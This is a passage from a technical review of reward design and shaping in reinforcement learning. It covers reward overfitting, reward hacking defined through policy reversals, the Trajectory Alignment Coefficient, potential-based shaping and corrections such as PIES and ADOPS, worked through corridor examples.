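These figures probably exaggerate the problem. With ten runs per reward, noise can change the order of rewards that perform similarly. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal, as in the corridor, so some of the difference comes from a new optimal policy rather than a different way of learning the same one. But some large differences remained when the runs were repeated. In 1,000 further runs, one reward led to an average total of about 94,000 with γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 with γ = 0.99.

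Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They tried about four rewards each, so they were solving a small outer problem by hand. The overfitting analysis covered the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid for the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had passed over an earlier reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a lenient test for overfitting, because the earlier reward had to do much better with only one algorithm, and the analysis did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings. It shows that the final rewards often transferred poorly, but not that they were the best for the learners the participants had chosen.

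The other common mistake did not depend on the learner. Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the optimal policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. As with the bonus in the corridor, the agent could repeatedly collect a reward for an intermediate step. Most participants (83%) set rewards by judging how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

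Some of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together but not when they were far apart. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat a designed reward only as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. The method infers the true objective from the reward and the training environment, then plans cautiously in new environments.

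Designers can also use the outer problem to test a reward more widely before anyone reuses it, as Usaratniwart and colleagues do with separate validation environments. A designer could similarly average over several learners, but would have to train each one on every candidate reward. Booth and colleagues note that many automated systems optimize the reward first, then fix it while tuning the network and other settings. They suggest that it may be better to optimize them together if the best reward depends on those settings.

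Learned rewards have had mixed results in such tests. Zheng and colleagues' lifetime reward transferred to a different learning algorithm, but Pappalardo and colleagues' reward helped much less on new kinds of task. Publications may also leave out details needed to reproduce a reward's original conditions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications and found that only one fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

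### A good policy, the right optimum and a reusable reward

Even a perfect outer score for the trained policy leaves two stronger claims about the reward open.

| Claim | How to test it | Corridor with b = 0.05, training stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| The final policy is good | run it and measure the task return | mostly true (0.86 out of 0.91) |
| The final reward has the right optimum | find the best policy for r̂ and measure its task return | false |
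| The reward is safe to reuse | repeat the test with the learners, budgets and environments that others will use | false for longer training |

The first two claims are independent. An agent trained on the plain task reward may never find the goal, even though that reward has the right optimum. Training with the bonus produces a good policy if it stops in time, despite the bonus having the wrong optimum. A limited agent can even do better on a reward whose optimum is wrong for the task, so there is no general reason to expect that solving the outer problem perfectly will keep the right optimum.

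The outer problem also provides little evidence about rewards in states that the trained policy rarely visits. A large bonus in an unexplored side corridor has no effect on the outer score until an agent finds it. A later agent that explores more may find the bonus and stay there.

A reward that changes during training can have the right optimum at some times and the wrong one at others. Suppose b falls from 0.05 to 0 during a run. The reward has the wrong optimum until b drops below 0.02, and the right one afterwards. No single policy is optimal throughout the run, and the final policy depends on the order and timing of the changes. If only the last reward is saved, what remains is the plain task reward, from which a new agent may learn nothing. Bahrpeyma notes that the classical guarantee for potential-based shaping covers a fixed potential, whereas both the learner and its guidance often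 change during training.

A reward with the right optimal policy can still be unsafe to optimize imperfectly. Under the stricter standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. In the corridor with b = 0.015, walking directly to the goal is optimal for both the task and the training reward. Two imperfect agents each walk right in every cell but one. The first turns back half the time in cell 8, and the second steps into the wall half the time in cell 0.

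| Agent | Task return | Training return |
|---|---|---|
| Turns back half the time in cell 8 | 0.896 | 0.923 |
| Steps into the wall half the time in cell 0 | 0.904 | 0.918 |

An agent that switched to turning back would improve its training return but get worse at the task, although full optimization would eventually fix the problem.

The paper proves that this kind of reversal is unavoidable over the set of all policies, except in trivial cases such as a reward that rates all policies equally. Restricting the set to policies that do sufficiently well on the training reward does not help. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable reward can exist, and the paper gives the exact conditions. The outer problem is a much weaker check, because it scores only the policies its learner produces.

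### Scoring a reward's alignment directly

A more direct test is the score that Muslimani and colleagues propose for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. This score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is based on Kendall's rank correlation. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. For a set of trajectory pairs, the score is

(P − Q) / √[ (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) ],

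where P counts the pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the pairs they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y those that tie only for the person. The score is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the corridor with b = 0.05, the task and the training reward give the same ranking of three trajectories: walking directly to the goal, reaching it ten steps later, and never leaving the wall. The score is therefore 1. A fourth trajectory circles around cell 8 forever. Its task return is zero, the same as staying at the wall, but its training return is the highest of the four. Adding it gives P = 3, Q = 2, X = 0 and Y = 1, which lowers the score to 0.18.

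The score can therefore reveal a misleading reward only if the sample includes the behaviour the reward wrongly favours. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied sample and generate theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small test domain, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200. But partly trained agents might not have learned to circle. A more direct way to find such behaviour is to train an agent on r̂ for much longer than usual and add its trajectories to the sample.

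In the study of practitioners, the "expert" rankings came from the task's own performance measure, so the participants' better choices show that practitioners can use the coefficient, not that people's rankings are reliable. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the coefficient from reward tuning to reward learning. If a designer optimizes a reward to score highly on a set of trajectories, those trajectories no longer provide an independent check on it.

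According to Muslimani and colleagues, some earlier measures compute a distance between two reward functions without training a policy, but they need a known true reward. This is a serious drawback in most applications. In bilevel reward design, however, the designer already has the task reward r and can use such a measure to compare r̂ with it. The measure would still not detect anything that r leaves out.

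### When the reward is only a training aid

A designer may reply that none of this matters if the training reward is temporary. r̂ is there to produce a policy, which the designer can check on the task before discarding r̂. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, another version of the paper on reward hacking, suggests viewing learned rewards as aids to policy learning rather than as specifications.

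The reply is sound if the designer freezes the policy after the check, nobody reuses the reward, and the check covers the conditions in which the policy will be used. In the corridor, an agent with a task return of 0.86 is equally useful whether or not its training reward favoured circling. The check also has to use a task reward that includes everything the designer cares about. Otherwise a flawed policy can pass, as the policy for scratching an itch would have done if checked on its reference reward.

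The check also needs fresh data. If the outer problem chose the best of hundreds of policies by score, the winning score is likely to be too high, because luck affects the choice. Detecting rare failures takes many test episodes. A policy that completes 300 independent episodes without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

The reply fails if the agent keeps learning from r̂ after the check, because further training can lead it to the behaviour that early stopping avoided. It also fails if someone else uses r̂ to train a new agent or treats r̂ as a description of the task.

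Planning agents such as those trained with PGRD use the reward for every decision, so the designer cannot discard it after training. With b = 0.05, a planner in cell 8 that looks two steps ahead walks to the goal. If it looks four steps ahead, circling once before finishing is worth 1.02, compared with 0.99 for finishing immediately. The planner replans after every move and chooses to circle again each time it returns to cell 8, so it never finishes. A reward that passed every check with the two-step planner can therefore fail with one that looks further ahead.

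## Constraints that keep the intended policy optimal, and what they cost

A designer cannot test a training reward with every learner that might later use it, but can restrict the search to rewards under which the intended policy is optimal. The outer problem is then only to find which of these rewards makes learning fastest. Such restrictions also exclude some rewards that would have helped the agent.

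### Learning only a potential

The simplest restriction is to let the outer problem adjust only a potential Φ. Take the corridor with n = 10 and γ = 0.99 again, where a bonus of b = 0.05 for entering cell 8 made circling the best policy. In potential form, Φ is b in cell 8 and zero elsewhere. Leaving cell 8 costs b, and coming back on the next step pays γb, so one circuit yields

−b + γ · γb = −b(1 − γ²),

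or about −0.001. From cell 8, circling forever is now worth −0.05, while walking to the goal is worth 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94. The difference is 0.99, the same as under the task reward.

Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, learn a potential from many related tasks. They train a network to approximate V\*, with separate outputs for the state value V(s) and the advantage A(s, a) of each action. For each sampled task, they update the network with one Q-learning step. The outer update then moves the shared starting parameters towards the result. The outer objective is therefore the accuracy of the value estimates, not the task return. In new tasks, V serves as the potential. *HMRL* (2020) also meta-learns a potential, whose input includes information about the environment.

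Zou and colleagues tested the method on cartpole tasks with different pole lengths, after 500 rounds of training with ten tasks each. New deep Q-networks reached the maximum of 200 steps much faster with the learned potential than without it. The potential also sped up DDPG, a different algorithm that chose the force on a continuous scale, even though the potential was learned on tasks with only two actions. The method also worked in grid mazes with new layouts.

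In another test, the agent kept the whole pretrained network and continued to adapt the potential. It reached 200 steps after four updates, compared with eight for MAML from the same starting parameters. This may say little about shaping. The shaped error for A is

r + γV(s′) − V(s) + γ max_a′ A(s′, a′) − A(s, a),

which is also the ordinary Q-learning error for V + A. The two methods differ in how they divide the update between the outputs, and this could explain the faster adaptation.

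Restricting the search to potentials also rules out rewards like the bird's recency bonus, which has to keep working for the agent's whole life.

### Strong and weak invariance

Potential-based shaping satisfies strong invariance, which means the training reward and the task reward have exactly the same optimal policies. ExpRD aims for weak invariance, under which the training reward may keep only some of those policies.

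In a square of four cells with γ = 0.9, an agent starts in the bottom left and earns 1 for reaching the top right. Both two-step routes are worth 0.9. A bonus of 0.01 for entering the top left cell raises the value of one route to 0.91, so only that route is optimal for the training reward. Weak invariance holds, but strong invariance doesn't. This doesn't matter to a designer who needs only one good policy. If the bonus exceeds about 0.21, the agent does better by entering the cell repeatedly, and weak invariance fails too. A reward of zero everywhere also violates weak invariance, because it makes every policy optimal, including bad ones.

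Requiring invariance directly allows more rewards than requiring the potential form. In the corridor, a plain bonus of 0.015 for entering cell 8 leaves the right policy optimal, although it is not potential-based. It keeps 30% of the early benefit of b = 0.05: the first small policy-gradient step improves the task return by about 4% more than it would without a bonus, compared with 14% more for b = 0.05. The potential form provides none of this benefit.

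However, the constraints require much more knowledge. The limit on the bonus depends on the discount factor and on how the environment responds to actions, and ExpRD needs a solved model to impose weak invariance. An agent still learning the task cannot check such constraints reliably.

### Keeping the task and the advice apart

A person may find it easier to give advice about actions than to write a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed converting any advice f into a potential Φ(s, a), which the agent learns as minus the discounted sum of future advice. They claimed that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged if Φ starts at zero.

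Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, show that the claim is false. The shaping terms telescope to minus the current potential of the chosen action, not the initial one, and the current potential can differ between actions. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −f(s, a) + γE[ Φ(s′, a′) ],

so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals f on average. The agent then trains on the task reward plus the advice, which is what the method should have avoided. This may explain why it did as badly as plain addition with the harmful hint in Hu and colleagues' cartpole test. The original experiments did not reveal the flaw because their advice was good. In one grid, for instance, it rewarded steps right and down when the goal was in the bottom right corner.

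Adding Φ(s, a) back when the agent compares actions restores the guarantee, but Behboudian and colleagues found that good advice then no longer sped up learning. They propose *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES) instead. The agent learns task values Q from r alone and advice values U from f alone, and picks the action that maximizes

Q(s, a) + ξU(s, a).

The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 over training. PIES reportedly reaches the optimal policy even with misleading advice and learns faster when the advice is good.

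Separate values let an agent learn about the task while following bad advice. Suppose bad advice makes the agent move back and forth between cells 8 and 9 of the corridor, and 10% of its actions are random. It steps into the goal on about one in 20 visits to cell 9, and each of these accidents updates Q. When ξ is low enough, the agent walks to the goal.

If the agent instead learns one set of values from r + ξf, these values still include old bonuses after the advice ends. With b = 0.05, circling is worth about 2.5. Even at the largest step size, α = 1, the agent needs about 90 more steps without the bonus before it values circling less than finishing.

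PIES guarantees the right policy only in the limit, and the designer must choose how fast ξ falls. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can waste experience on bad advice and drop good advice too early.

A designer can also require the trained policy π to do at least as well on the task as a policy π_r that trains on the task reward alone:

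maximize Ĵ(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_r),

where Ĵ is the return under the training reward. This requires training a second policy, and the protection is only as good as that policy. If π_r has not found the goal in the corridor, its task return is zero. Circling also has a task return of zero, so it satisfies the constraint.

### How potential-based shaping can still speed up learning

Two results make potential-based shaping seem unlikely to help at all. Wiewiora proved that, for Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as initializing the Q-table to the potential Φ. An agent with shaped rewards and an agent initialized this way behave identically if they learn from the same experience and choose actions only by the differences between action values, as greedy, ε-greedy and softmax agents do. Gupta and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged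 and can increase the variance of its estimate.

However, a different starting point can make a large difference, and it accounted for the step penalty's advantage over the goal reward on the 60-state chain. According to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), Dann and colleagues found that learning speed for ε-greedy agents depends on how optimistic the initial values are relative to the potential.

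In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Müller and Kudenko show that the initial value estimates matter even with the ideal potential, V\*. The correct action is then worth zero, so if the estimates also start at zero, trying that action does not change its estimate, and the agent has to try each wrong action to rule it out. If the estimates start slightly below zero, the correct action's estimate rises above the others the first time the agent tries it. Zou and colleagues' theorem that V\* is optimal for learning efficiency therefore holds only in a limited sense. The immediate rewards identify the best action, but a particular learner may still do better with a different potential.

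The designer can get the same effect by shifting the potential. Adding a constant c to Φ in every non-terminal state changes the reward by −(1 − γ)c on each step before the last and by −c on the last step. By Wiewiora's result, this is equivalent to raising every value in the initial table by c, which explains how a shift that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged can affect learning.

A designer often cannot simply set a neural network's initial value estimates to Φ, because changing one estimate also changes others. A shaping reward can supply the same information without changing the network. For example, Zou and colleagues' potential worked with new networks with random weights.

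How fast a policy-gradient method learns depends on both the average and the noise of its updates. In the two-action problem with task rewards of 1 and 0, suppose both actions have probability 0.5 and the episode ends after one choice. A potential Φ(s) in the starting state subtracts the same number from both returns. The table shows the resulting updates to θ, the difference between the two logits.

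| Φ(s) | Update after the good action | Update after the bad action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

With a potential of 0.5, every sample gives the exact gradient, while with a potential of 2 the variance is nine times as high as without shaping. The best potential here is the value of the current policy, 0.5, not V\*, which is 1. Many learners already reduce noise by subtracting a learned critic's value estimate from the return, so shaping helps them mainly early on, while the critic is still inaccurate.

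A critic can also make shaping change the average update. Gupta and colleagues' result assumes that the learner adds up all the rewards that follow an action, but many learners use only one or a few rewards and estimate the rest with a critic. Without shaping, a critic that starts at zero gives no signal in the corridor before the first success. With V\* as the potential and γ = 0.9, an early step left has an immediate error of −0.19 · V\*(s), so the agent can learn which way to go before it finds the goal.

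Bahrpeyma also cites a 2022 proof, by a different Gupta and colleagues, that certain shaping rewards can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs when it uses them in a method that explores rarely seen states.

### Correcting intrinsic rewards

Exploration bonuses usually don't have the potential form, but an algorithm can subtract them later. *ELLA* (2021) rewards an agent for completing simple instructions on the way to a harder one, then subtracts the accumulated bonus at the end of every successful episode. Each successful episode then has the same return as under the task reward. But an agent that never finishes keeps its bonuses, so they still have to be small. In the corridor without a time limit, b has to stay below about 0.02, almost the same limit as without the correction.

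Bahrpeyma describes two 2024 methods by Forbes and colleagues that extend such corrections to every episode. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (PBIM) subtracts the expected total bonus at the end of the episode. *Generalized Reward Matching* (GRM) lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, as long as all of them are subtracted by the end. Both methods preserve the optimal policies of tasks that end, provided that no correction depends on later actions.

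Because of discounting, a later penalty that cancels a bonus has to be larger than the bonus. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.05 takes a penalty of 0.0505 on the next step. If the agent receives the bonus on step 8 of a 1,000-step episode and the penalty comes at the end, the penalty has to be 0.05/0.99⁹⁹², or about 1,070. Reaching the goal earns a reward of only 1, so a learner may have great difficulty with a penalty this large. Cancelling the bonus early keeps the penalty small but leaves less incentive to explore.

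*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping* (ADOPS), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2025, corrects the reward for each action. The agent estimates task values and intrinsic values separately. If an action's task value is below the policy's average, ADOPS lowers the action's reward until its combined task and intrinsic value is also below the policy's average combined value. Otherwise, ADOPS raises the reward if necessary to make the action's combined value at least as high as that average.

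Suppose the agent circles between cells 8 and 9 of the corridor to collect the bonus of 0.05. In cell 9, stepping back is worth 2.51 in intrinsic reward and nothing on the task, while entering the goal is worth 1. ADOPS adds 1.51 to the reward for entering the goal, so the two actions have equal value. Once the agent sometimes enters the goal, stepping back is worse than average on the task, and ADOPS lowers the reward for stepping back.

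According to Bahrpeyma, ADOPS kept the benefit of exploration bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. The earlier corrections did no better there than exploration without shaping. ADOPS also works in tasks that never end. But its guarantee assumes that the learner settles on a stable policy, and its correction depends on estimates that may be wrong. Before the agent has found the goal, it cannot tell from its task estimates that entering the goal is better than stepping back.

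### When the guarantees fail

The proof for potential-based shaping requires the potential that the agent receives on entering a state to cancel when it leaves. This can fail if the potential changes during training. Suppose Φ falls from 0.05 to 0.01 while the agent is in cell 8. If the program always uses the latest potential, the agent receives γ · 0.05 for entering and loses only 0.01 for leaving. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the program uses the same version of Φ when the agent enters a state and when it next leaves.

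If a learned potential depends on the agent's own values or past data, the result applies to a larger decision process that includes the learner's state. Bahrpeyma warns that the result does not carry over to the original task.

A nonzero potential at the end of an episode also adds reward. If a network assigns a potential of 0.6 to a dead-end exit, the agent gets a bonus of γ · 0.6 for leaving there. A time limit can have the same effect if the program treats the last state as terminal without setting its potential to zero.

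Replay buffers, which store past steps for reuse, can bring circling back even if the program calculated every reward correctly at the time. Suppose the stored steps from cell 7 to cell 8 date from when Φ in cell 8 was 0.05, and the stored steps back to cell 7 date from when it was 0.01. An agent that learns from both sees a profit of

−0.01 + 0.99² · 0.05 ≈ 0.039

per circuit. Circling forever then appears to be worth 1.96, compared with at most 0.98 for walking to the goal. Recalculating both potentials in every stored reward with the latest Φ removes the false profit, but the rewards then change with each new version of Φ. Updating only one of the two breaks the guarantee. Bahrpeyma could not determine which of these a 2026 preprint by Müller and Kudenko does, and therefore leaves its claim of invariance unconfirmed.

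Reward normalization causes similar problems. Dividing all rewards by a fixed positive number is harmless, but many programs divide by a running estimate of their spread, so the rewards for arriving in a state and then leaving it may be scaled differently and no longer cancel. Subtracting a running average can change the optimum. If the average is −0.02, subtracting it adds 0.02 to every step. In the corridor, never finishing is then worth 2, while walking to the goal from cell 0 is worth 1.10. Clipping large rewards can also break the cancellation. If an agent gains 1 on each of three steps and then loses 3 by going back to the start, clipping the loss to −1 leaves it with a net gain of 2 per loop.

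The guarantees in the table assume that the designer avoids these problems.

| Method | Guarantee | Knowledge required | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer loop without constraints | none, though it selects for task return | the task reward | protection from a wrong optimum |
| Fixed potential, designed or learned | the same optimal policies as the task | a rough value estimate, or many related tasks | action-specific rewards and lasting help for limited agents |
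| Weak invariance as a constraint | every optimal policy for r̂ is optimal for the task | a solved model of the environment | use in large or unknown environments |
| Constraint on task return | at least as good on the task as a comparison policy | a second trained policy | protection when that policy is poor |
| PIES | the optimal policy in the limit | advice and a schedule | help from the advice late in training |
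| PBIM and GRM | the same optimal policies, in tasks that end | an intrinsic reward | some of the incentive to explore, or small and stable rewards |
| ADOPS | the same optimal policies, if learning settles | accurate task and intrinsic values | a guarantee that holds regardless of estimation errors |
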